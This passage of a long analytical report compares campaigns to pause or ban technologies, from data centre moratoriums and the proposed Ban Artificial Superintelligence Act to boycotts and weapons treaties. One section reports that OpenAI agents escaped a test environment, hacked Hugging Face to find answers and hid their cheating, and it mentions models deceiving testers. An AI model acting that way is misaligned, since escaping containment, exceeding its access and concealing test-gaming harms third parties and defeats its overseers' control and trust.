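The industry's main objection is that a pause stops good projects along with bad ones. Inver Grove Heights, Minnesota, for example, turned away a proposal with closed-loop cooling, which reuses its water. Business groups also fear losing investment. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association opposed a proposed state ban on data centres above 25 MW, but one of its directors conceded that "frustration like this does not come out of nowhere" (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot*, 2026). Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, said that developers now have to assume any state could follow New York (Long and Webb, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, 2026).

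Some politicians in both parties argue that a national pause would help China. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said it would "hand AI over to China". The delays so far are too small to have that effect. A long national pause might, especially if China kept building, so the argument is much stronger against Sanders's proposal than against a six-month halt in Alabama.

Campaigners reply that voluntary promises are not enough and that officials need time to write enforceable rules before data centres are built. They have a good example in Texas, where Public Citizen complained that the agency had resumed issuing permits after a pause without sharing the review's results with communities or explaining how it would use them. But a pause helps only if officials use the time. Edmond, Oklahoma, has extended its moratorium until June 2027 to keep studying possible rules, and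 in such cases a developer can fairly ask when the study will end.

The evidence to the end of 2026 suggests that the pauses have changed the terms on which companies build data centres more than they have slowed or moved AI. This is a reasonable result for residents worried about their bills or water, but a poor one for people who want less AI. The two groups have been useful allies, but better terms could divide them, because residents whose electricity bills stop rising may no longer object to a data centre, even if it is training a model that Sanders considers dangerous.

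## Campaigns to pause or ban frontier AI

Pauses on data centres limit where companies can run AI, but other campaigners want to stop companies from building the most powerful models. Since 2023 their demands have grown from a six-month pause to a permanent ban with prison sentences. No leading company has cited a campaign as its reason for pausing training. OpenAI did halt some training in August 2026, after a security failure. A month later, the heads of four leading AI companies called for slower progress.

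### From six months to forever

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter to all AI laboratories. It asked them to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly.

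In October 2025, the institute made its next major demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe, as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). This was a conditional moratorium, though the statement called it a prohibition. It was also narrower than the 2023 letter, which would have stopped the next generation of models. Because it covered only superintelligence, people who liked ChatGPT could sign it without asking for improvements to stop. Its supporters ranged from Bengio and his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser.

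More than 40 organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March 2026, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Progressive Democrats of America and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The declaration kept the conditional prohibition on superintelligence and added demands that mattered more to these groups, such as protecting children and making AI companies legally liable for harm.

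| Date | Demand | What would stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| October 2025 | Statement | Developing superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| March 2026 | Declaration | Developing superintelligence | The same conditions |
| September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence | Permanently |
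| | | Other advanced AI development | Until a new department has set safety rules |

### What the act would do

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and presented it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was initially unclear how much support the bill would get because the sponsors had not yet released its full text.

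The act would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce the ban. According to Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced AI and get approval before releasing it to the public.

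Companies would have to pause advanced AI development until the department had set its rules, though Casar said the pause would not cover all AI. The pause would have no fixed end date. Congress would have to fund the department, the Senate would have to confirm its head, and federal agencies often take more than a year to write major rules. The pause could easily last longer than the six months campaigners wanted in 2023.

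Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means losing the legal right to exist. The United States would also have to seek a worldwide ban through treaties, cooperation with allies, and export controls.

### Matching humans or exceeding them

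The official summary of the act defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

Most press accounts left out the word "match". The Associated Press's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), Semafor's *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026) and Roll Call describe a ban on AI that exceeds human abilities. The sponsors contributed to the confusion. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". MeriTalk, which covers government technology, printed both versions in one article.

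That one word determines whether the act would ban artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly equals a person at most mental work), which several companies are openly trying to build. If the ban covers only AI that exceeds humans, a company could build a system equal to its own researchers and run thousands of copies to develop a better one, so a ban meant to keep humans in control might apply too late.

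A threshold at human level would apply earlier, but might cover systems that already exist. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI was "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". The summary does not specify whether "human" means an average person or an expert, or how many domains make a broad range, and a court would need to know both before imprisoning an engineer.

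Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design biological weapons. This could affect current models more than the main definition does, since some have already deceived the people testing them. The summary is milder because it has the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company could keep a system after removing them.

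### After the letter and the statement

No leading company announced a pause after the 2023 letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the letter lacked most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. Google announced in May that it was training its next model, Gemini. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. No one released a model clearly better than GPT-4 during the six months the letter had asked for, mainly because such models took longer than that to build.

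The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the letter exaggerated what the models could do and would probably benefit the firms it was supposed to restrain. Timnit Gebru, who had exposed errors in facial analysis software, and her co-authors complained that fear of hypothetical future AI distracted people from the harm AI was already doing.

That September, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told the Guardian that the letter had made more impact than he expected. He cited Senate hearings with technology executives and the AI summit Britain was about to host. He also said many executives privately wanted to slow down but could not do it alone.

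ChatGPT's popularity had already made AI a political subject, so Congress would probably have held hearings without the letter. More likely, the letter made losing control of AI a respectable topic at those hearings. The critics' charge is just as hard to prove. Investment in AI soared after the letter, but it was already rising, and investors had a working product to be excited about.

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause or delay its models if they became too capable for its safeguards, and OpenAI and Meta later made similar promises. The companies presented these as their own safety policies. Sanders and Casar complained in their September 2026 press release that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to honor its promise. The complaint was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some training two weeks earlier. But Anthropic had weakened its promise in February 2026, dropping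 the commitment to pause alone because it thought doing so would help nobody if less careful rivals continued.

The 2025 statement did not slow the companies either. Two weeks after it appeared, Microsoft announced a team to build what it called "humanist superintelligence". The statement was more useful in Congress. In March 2026 Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law on AI's dangers. The bill's supporting text cites both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement, but the bill has not become law. There is no sign that the declaration of March 2026 changed any company's policy.

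### The escape that changed the argument

In July 2026, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a closed test environment. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

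*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) adds that the company was also slowing releases. OpenAI cited security and alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. This is the clearest example so far of a leading company doing what the 2023 letter asked, though OpenAI attributed the pause to its own failure rather than to the campaign.

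Despite the pause, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, though Astra may not have been the model it had stopped training. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in mid-August to a motor race under a caution flag, but pointed out that nobody had formally agreed to slow down.

Pressure to slow AI development then built quickly. On 9 September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described the company's appeals for restraint. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* in The Times of Israel. On 11 September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had told his staff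 OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

The next day Anthropic's chief executive published an essay calling for slower progress, and within nine hours Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed its general direction. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. However, Musk had signed the 2023 letter.

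### What the companies asked for and what they did

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for less than the campaigners wanted. He stated that pacing did not mean halting training, and wrote that the 2023 proposal for a pause "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

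Amodei wanted governments to require every frontier company to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. He also wanted democratic governments to help companies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, since competition law might forbid some of these agreements. He wanted the United States to negotiate with China as well. According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), he thought a ban on narrow uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be among the hardest. He would not slow American companies by more than their lead over Chinese ones.

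Altman welcomed national safety rules but said OpenAI did not need to wait for them. He promised to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic had done, and said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic's evaluators had started by November. That month Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest stock market launch on record, according to the news agency report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

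Both companies continued to release more capable models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman supported limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, but called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The companies have changed who can inspect their work, but outsiders still cannot tell whether the companies are developing models more slowly than they otherwise would.

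David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favored them over competitors. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* raises a similar suspicion that the companies were making a strategic retreat. OpenAI did have another reason to slow down, because heavy use of Astra had left the company short of computing power and it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. But Anthropic's decision to let in evaluators before any law required it is some evidence against the most cynical reading.

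Competition still makes a coordinated slowdown difficult. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin doubts that one will happen, given the companies' conflicting incentives. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported disagreement over the idea within days.

### Boycotting a chatbot

The best-known consumer boycott of 2026, QuitGPT, urged people to cancel ChatGPT. It spread in February after reports that Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to a political group supporting President Trump, and grew when OpenAI made its deal with the Pentagon at the end of the month. The organisers soon claimed that 1.5 million people had taken part, but they counted some who had only signed up or shared messages. Sensor Tower, a market research firm, estimated that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the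 day before.

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). If all 1.5 million boycott participants had left for good, OpenAI would have lost fewer than one in 500 of those users. By September 2026 the company had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The two totals may not cover the same products, but the boycott was too small to reverse OpenAI's growth.

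Many of those who quit moved to Claude, which became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. That was a success for people who objected to OpenAI's politics or military work, but it achieved almost nothing for anyone hoping to slow frontier AI, because the money went to another company building frontier models.

### Congress and the public

The superintelligence ban has little chance of passing soon. The Associated Press said it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and the bill faces the same January deadline as the facial recognition bill. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections may help the sponsors get a hearing when they reintroduce it, but Trump could veto it. Many Democrats also want something milder. Representative Ro Khanna, for instance, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

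Some of the campaigners' allies hesitated to support the act. The Alliance for Secure AI had endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, but its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said "a more measured approach" than the act was necessary. The declaration's prohibition, which would end when scientists and the public are satisfied, is easier to support than the act's permanent one with long prison sentences.

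Several current employees of AI companies publicly backed the act, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, even though it went against part of their employers' plans. They kept their jobs, so they may still have some influence inside the companies. Coxon gave up his influence by resigning, but his departure drew far more attention than their support did.

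Opinion polls suggest that the public favours caution. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute was campaigning for that position, but the title of a later poll from a more neutral source, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), suggests similar public concern. People who want AI to develop more slowly may still oppose a permanent ban.

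### Promises of human control

Governments have been more willing to promise human control of AI than to stop its development. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control. The Prime Minister's Office plans to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham wants to agree international principles before passing a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

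Trump told the UN in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won superintelligence would win. But by November, according to Amodei, the White House had issued an Accord on Super Intelligence that recommended steps similar to using outside evaluators. The United States and China had also agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

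Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

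None of these statements would prevent a country from building superintelligence. They also don't define control, so a government could sign all of them and keep racing to build it. Burnham's proposal could become stricter if the independent checks gave inspectors access to the companies, but it is still only a proposal.

### How much credit the campaigns deserve

The order of events suggests that the campaigns do not deserve most of the credit. For three years they did not visibly slow any leading company. OpenAI then paused some training within weeks of the escape, and the White House was already planning to vet frontier models in August, before Sanders and Casar announced their bill. Amodei said he changed his mind because of the escape and the speed at which AI was helping to build better AI. Coxon's resignation and the approaching elections added to the pressure.

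Company leaders have little reason to credit people who want to shut down part of their business, so their silence does not prove that the campaigns had no effect. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it had not chosen, and cites Sanders's bill as the extreme example of such a crackdown. If so, the bill influenced the companies even though Congress was unlikely to pass it. Amodei's essay appeared nine days after the bill was announced, which is consistent with this explanation but equally consistent with the others.

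It is more plausible that the campaigns shaped the response in Congress. Campaigners had spent years arguing that companies could lose control of AI before OpenAI's agents escaped. They had also brought unions and Christian groups into the same coalition and had a proposal that lawmakers could turn into a bill. Sanders had already cited their appeals in March. The escape gave more politicians a reason to listen. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that some were calling for a halt again in late November, after Meta's chief warned that superintelligence was arriving.

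## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The campaigns against frontier AI have so far changed the political debate more than the technology, and several older campaigns ended much the same way. The table compares all the campaigns as of December 2026. A question mark marks a judgement based on thin evidence. Displacement excludes substitutes, such as the coal that replaced German nuclear power.

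| What people refused | Deployment effect | Governance effect | Displacement | Influence lost | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, United States | Arsenal destroyed | Helped make the 1972 treaty possible | None shown | None | Since 1969 |
| Biological weapons, Soviet Union | None; programme grew | Signed the treaty, then broke it | None shown | None | Broken from about 1973 |
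| Antipersonnel mines | Over 55 million destroyed | Treaty with 162 members | Little? | Little | Since 1999; five members left |
| Nuclear tests above ground | Far less fallout | 1963 treaty | High, to underground tests | None | Since 1963 |
| Nuclear arms race (freeze) | 50 fewer MX missiles? | Pressure for the 1987 treaty? | None known | Disputed | Freeze never adopted; 1987 treaty ended in 2019 |
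| All nuclear weapons (2017 treaty) | None visible | 75 members, none nuclear-armed | None | None | In force since 2021 |
| Nuclear power, Austria | Finished plant never started | Ban, now constitutional | Little? | None | Since 1978 |
| Nuclear power, Germany | 17 reactors closed | Phase-out law | Small | None | Since 2011 |
| Nuclear power, Belgium | Five of seven reactors closed | Phase-out law, later repealed | Unknown | None | 2003–2025 |
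| Nuclear power, United States | A few plants stopped; little effect on orders? | Stricter safety rules? | Unknown | None | Shoreham closed since 1989 |
| GM crops, Europe | Almost none grown | Strict EU law, national opt-outs | Some research moved | None | Since 1998; looser for edited plants from 2028 |
| GM food aid, Zambia | Grain refused, food delayed | Government kept its ban | Unknown | None | Through the 2002 drought |
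| Golden Rice, Philippines | Planting stopped | Court revoked the permit | None known | None | Since April 2024, under appeal |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | About seven months' delay | NIH guidelines | Little | None; probably gained some | 1974–1975 |
| Pregnancies with edited embryos | Only three known births | Scientific norm and many national rules | Small so far? | None | Since 2015; broken in 2018 |
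| Mirror bacteria | None; nobody can make them yet | UNESCO recommendation | None known | None | Since 2024 |
| Facial recognition, local police | Lower local use? | About 20 city bans, some repealed; state limits | Small | Little | One year in Virginia; since 2019 in San Francisco |
| Facial recognition sales, three companies | Little? | Support for legislation? | High? | Some? | Since 2020 |
| Live facial recognition, EU police | Prevented some growth? | Binding ban with exceptions | None known | None | Since February 2025 |
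| Project Maven, Google | Small? | Company AI principles | High? | Some? | Weapons pledge lasted 2018–2025 |
| Autonomous weapons, KAIST | None shown | Public promise | Unknown | None | Since 2018 |
| Services to Unit 8200, Microsoft | Little? | Higher expectations of cloud companies? | High? | Little? | Since September 2025 |
| Two military uses, Anthropic | Unknown | Court rulings, clause in a defence bill | Unknown | Little? | Since February 2026 |
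| Autonomous weapons (treaty campaign) | None visible | Nonbinding resolution, more talks | None | None | No treaty yet |
| Data centres, local pauses | About 2.3 GW delayed | Nearly 500 pauses and bans | Some? | Little? | Often six months to a year |
| Data centres, state pauses | Unknown | Permit freezes in three states | Unknown | None | Under two months for Texas permits; a year in New York |
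| Frontier AI development | None visible | Shaped debate and bills? | None | Little | No lasting halt |
| ChatGPT (consumer boycott) | Fewer than one in 500 users left | None | High, to Claude | None | Unknown |

The "influence lost" column is mostly empty because most refusers had little influence to lose. Villagers at Wyhl and British shoppers had no say over reactor design or seed research before they objected. Nearly all the entries where a loss of influence has to be argued for concern companies.

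### Seven conditions, tested in pairs

These 28 efforts can suggest what makes refusal succeed, but they cannot prove it, because they are few and were chosen for being well known or instructive. Each of the seven conditions can be present or absent, which gives 128 possible combinations, and most of these are missing from the table. For example, the Berg letter on recombinant DNA came early and had a narrow target, and the technology had few builders, so it is impossible to tell from its success which of these conditions mattered.

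**Low value to those giving it up.** Nixon gave up lethal biological weapons after his staff could find no clearly defined military use for them. Their assessment came before his decision, so the evidence of low value is not just that he gave the weapons up, which would make the argument circular. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Germany's reactors fit worst, because closing them cost the country billions of euros a year. The condition works better if it refers to the value for whoever makes the decision, since the politicians who closed the plants did not own them and most voters approved.

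**A technology may be easier to restrain when few people can build or use it.** Any American police department could buy facial recognition, while He Jiankui needed a fertility clinic as well as gene-editing tools to produce edited babies. The restraint on edited babies has held better, although his prison sentence probably helped. Nuclear weapons are a strong counterexample. In the early 1980s two governments owned almost all the world's warheads, so a freeze needed only their agreement, but it still failed. Having few builders makes an agreement easier to negotiate and monitor, but they may still not want one.

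The cases differ in whether those who refused controlled a bottleneck. A county can stop a data centre on a given site by refusing a permit, whereas IBM, Amazon and Microsoft could stop only their own sales of facial recognition. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in three months. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that $64 billion of planned investment stopped in the third quarter.

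Those sums count announced investment, and SemiAnalysis expected local pauses to delay only 2.3 GW. Developers can often move to another site, so a county can block only a small share of the possible sites, while a state can block many more. New York may soon use that power more fully. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reports that a bill with stringent rules for data centres was on its way to the governor in December.

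The Berg letter is hard to fit with the other cases. Other scientists complied with the letter, even though in July 1974 its signatories could not withhold money or permission from anyone outside their own laboratories.

Narrow demands are easier to accept, partly because they leave governments room to continue. Both superpowers signed the 1963 test ban treaty, which exempted underground tests, and both kept testing underground. Neither adopted the freeze, which would have stopped the whole arms race. Anthropic's case fits this pattern worst, because it refused only two military uses of Claude and the Pentagon still declared the company a security risk.

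**Restrictions tended to work better when they came before wide use.** The EU restricted live facial recognition while its police rarely used it. American cities acted when police use was already widespread, and they struggled to enforce their bans. Landmines are an exception. Armies had used them for more than a century, as Global Rift points out, but governments still destroyed tens of millions. Early bans also tend to look more effective than they are, because nobody can observe the use they prevented.

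Legal bans held better than voluntary pledges in some cases but not in others. Google needed only to edit a web page to drop its weapons pledge, and did so within seven years. Austria's ban on nuclear power has lasted 48 years, and changing it now would require changing the constitution. With biological weapons, the voluntary commitment held better than the legal one. Nixon's renunciation was a unilateral policy until the treaty came into force in 1975, and it held apart from a small stock the CIA kept. The Soviet Union built Biopreparat despite its treaty obligation.

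**Verification.** Foreign instruments could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, and the states that signed the 1963 treaty stopped setting them off. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and it took defectors to reveal the scale of the Soviet programme. Verification can catch cheats but can't stop members from leaving openly, so the landmine withdrawals are the hardest case for this condition. Verification also makes the record more reliable. Nobody inspects fertility clinics for edited embryos, so the count of three known births is less certain than a count of destroyed mines.

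### Why bans weaken

Exceptions weaken some bans from the first day. Europe's refusal of GM food left out animal feed, which was the main use of imported soya. Campaigners often accept such exceptions because the ban would not pass without them, so it matters whether the exception covers what people most wanted to stop. Pittsburgh's exception did, because it let police keep using the state's facial recognition software. The nuclear test ban still allowed underground tests, but those were not what parents worried about fallout most wanted to stop.

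New threats make a banned technology more valuable to the government that gave it up. Russia's invasion of Ukraine led five European countries to leave the landmine treaty and Belgium to decide to keep two nuclear reactors it had planned to close. A rise in homicides also weakened the facial recognition ban in New Orleans. The landmine treaty still seems to restrain most of its members. ABC News names Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran as governments whose forces recently used antipersonnel mines, and only Ukraine belongs to the treaty.

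A change of government can undo a ban even without a new threat. Merkel's coalition extended the lives of German reactors in 2010, eight years after the Greens and Social Democrats had limited them. Elections can also strengthen restrictions. Data Center Watch found candidates in several American states who blamed their defeats on their support for data centres, which gives their successors good reason to be wary of supporting them too.

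Supply from elsewhere most weakens promises that bind only one company or city. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own because it expected less careful rivals to carry on. Whoever stops alone bears the full burden of stopping but may barely change the total supply, so the promise becomes harder to defend each year.

A ban can still have effects after it is lifted if it destroyed something expensive. Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out, but five of its reactors are still closed. Finland has to buy new landmines to replace the million it destroyed. A ban on software leaves much less to rebuild. New Orleans lifted its ban on facial recognition in July 2022, and within a year its police had run 13 searches.

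### Forty contested algorithms

Larger samples provide a partial check on these patterns. Johnson and colleagues searched three databases of AI incidents and consulted academics and campaigners to find their 40 contested algorithms, 16 of them outside the United States. They built a timeline for each from news reports, court documents and other public sources, then compared the timelines for recurring events and differences, a method called thematic analysis. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 algorithms.

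Most of these organisations chose to stop without a court or new law forcing them. Organisations dropped chatbots and other consumer products faster than systems that agencies used on people who often did not know about them. Stand-alone products were also easier to drop than those that other procedures depended on. Similarly, Google could leave Project Maven in 2018 far more easily than Palantir could today.

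Publicity often sped up the decision to abandon a tool. Oregon's human services department had spent four years piloting an algorithm that predicted child maltreatment. Two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about the algorithm, the department decided to drop it. Court cases were much slower. Arkansas took three years to abandon an algorithm that had cut disabled people's home care, and lawyers in Idaho spent 2,000 hours on a similar case and more than $40,000 on experts.

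Johnson and colleagues conclude that explicit bans take far less time and money than lawsuits under existing laws. This comparison probably overstates the advantage of bans, because the disputes that reach court are those in which the owner has already refused to give way. Campaigners may also spend years persuading a council to pass a ban.

The figure of 24 also needs care because the researchers counted a product as abandoned if at least one of its users had dropped it. By that rule, facial recognition would count as abandoned because San Francisco gave it up. PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen, was counted as abandoned although public records showed that dozens of American cities still had contracts for it. Its maker renamed itself Geolitica, and another police supplier later bought some of its technology.

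Suppliers can move on like this partly because they lose little. When Arkansas settled with three people whose care it had cut, the state paid $460,000 and the algorithm's developer paid nothing. The 24 cases provide good evidence that critics can win in a particular place, but little about total use.

### Boycotts and share prices

Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University, studied boycotts statistically. For *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011), assistants searched five national newspapers for boycotts of publicly traded companies in the United States between 1990 and 2005. They found 133 boycotts with 189 targets, of which King could analyse 177.

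King measured the damage by comparing each company's share price with what the wider market would have predicted. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *βM*)

Here *R* is the share's actual return that day and *M* is the market's. King estimated *α*, the share's usual return when the market is flat, and *β*, its sensitivity to the market, from the 239 days before the period of interest. Suppose *α* is zero and *β* is 1.2. If the market rises 1%, the share should rise 1.2%, so a rise of only 0.7% is an abnormal return of −0.5%. King added up the abnormal returns for the day of the announcement and the day after, and excluded cases in which other company news, such as an earnings report, came out on either day.

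Share prices fell by an average of 0.5% after a boycott began and by another 0.7% for each day of national coverage, according to the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). About a quarter of the boycotts won a concession. Demonstrations and celebrity support brought more coverage but had no effect on the initial fall in the share price. Companies that ranked highly for reputation received 4.4 times as much coverage as unranked ones.

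Lost sales are usually a small part of this pressure. King said in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017) that a typical boycott has little impact on revenue and that media attention is the best predictor of success. An earlier study, *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008), found that media attention made boycotted companies more likely to concede to activists' demands, especially if the company's reputation had recently declined.

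The study does not fully separate the effects of a boycott from those of the scandal behind it. Activists boycotted Mitsubishi in 1996 after revelations that it had tolerated sexual harassment, and investors could have sold their shares because of the revelations alone. The sample also leaves out every boycott that the newspapers did not cover, so the success rate for boycotts in general is probably lower than a quarter.

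The organizers of most of the boycotts also demanded less than abolition campaigners do. The most common grievances were religious (23%) and racial (13%), and Toyota, for instance, could satisfy part of Jesse Jackson's demands by withdrawing an advertisement. KAIST could end the boycott against it just as easily, by making a promise. King (2021) has since argued that pressure from social movements too often produces symbolic gestures, and IBM's carefully worded withdrawal from "general-purpose" facial recognition is a fair example.

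British supermarkets made a substantial concession when they removed GM ingredients, but they could buy non-GM soya instead. OpenAI has no comparable substitute for its main product and no publicly traded shares whose price a boycott could lower.

### Refusals that may only have ceded influence

Of these cases, Google's withdrawal from Project Maven comes closest to a refusal that achieved little except a loss of influence. Other companies took over the work, the programme grew, and Google eventually dropped the pledge it had made in response to the protest. Anthropic's later contract terms suggest that a supplier could sometimes negotiate limits, but Google withdrew before trying to.

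This reading would be wrong if Pentagon records showed that Maven lost a year or more, or that its image analysis became noticeably worse. It would also be wrong if emails from 2018 showed that officials had already rejected any limits, because Google would then have had no influence to give up, or if the people who wrote Anthropic's policy confirmed that the protest helped later companies set their own terms. Even on the present evidence, the refusal had some effect, because Google's principles contributed to its decision not to compete for the Pentagon's cloud contract.

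Amazon's halt on police use of Rekognition is a weaker candidate. Police could turn to Clearview, and Amazon could no longer set conditions on how they used its own software. But Amazon kept lobbying on the subject, and it had shown little interest in strict conditions while it was selling to police. Purchasing records from the departments that had used Rekognition would help show whether they replaced it. If most did not, the halt reduced police use of facial recognition and Amazon gave up very little.

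## What the cases imply for stances toward frontier AI

People who worry about frontier AI disagree about whether to boycott the companies, ban particular uses, pause development, ban superintelligence permanently, or work with the companies to make AI safer. The older campaigns give each stance some support, but none tried to stop a technology that was useful for almost everything and that people could copy as a file.

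### Refusing to work for AI companies or buy from them

The QuitGPT boycott of ChatGPT aims to make OpenAI "stop enabling authoritarianism", in the words of an organiser interviewed in *Raving Against the Machine*. Supporters expect it to work because taking part is easy. Cancelling takes ten seconds and the alternatives are just as good or better, according to the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*. Being able to switch easily to a competitor helps a boycott of one company but not a campaign against AI in general.

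Public anger did change one plan. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI rules, but they stopped after giving $25 million. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, links this decision to a wide backlash and to tension among OpenAI's staff, rather than to the boycott in particular. The decision fits King's finding that bad publicity puts more pressure on companies than lost sales do. It was also an easy concession, since OpenAI did not have to change its product.

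Refusing to work could slow AI only if researchers were hard to replace. Google's staff ended their company's part in Project Maven, but other companies had engineers who could do the work. Frontier research needs rarer skills. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to it. A refusal by most of them would matter, but their very high pay gives them a reason not to refuse, and AI that can do research would make them easier to replace.

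### Banning particular uses

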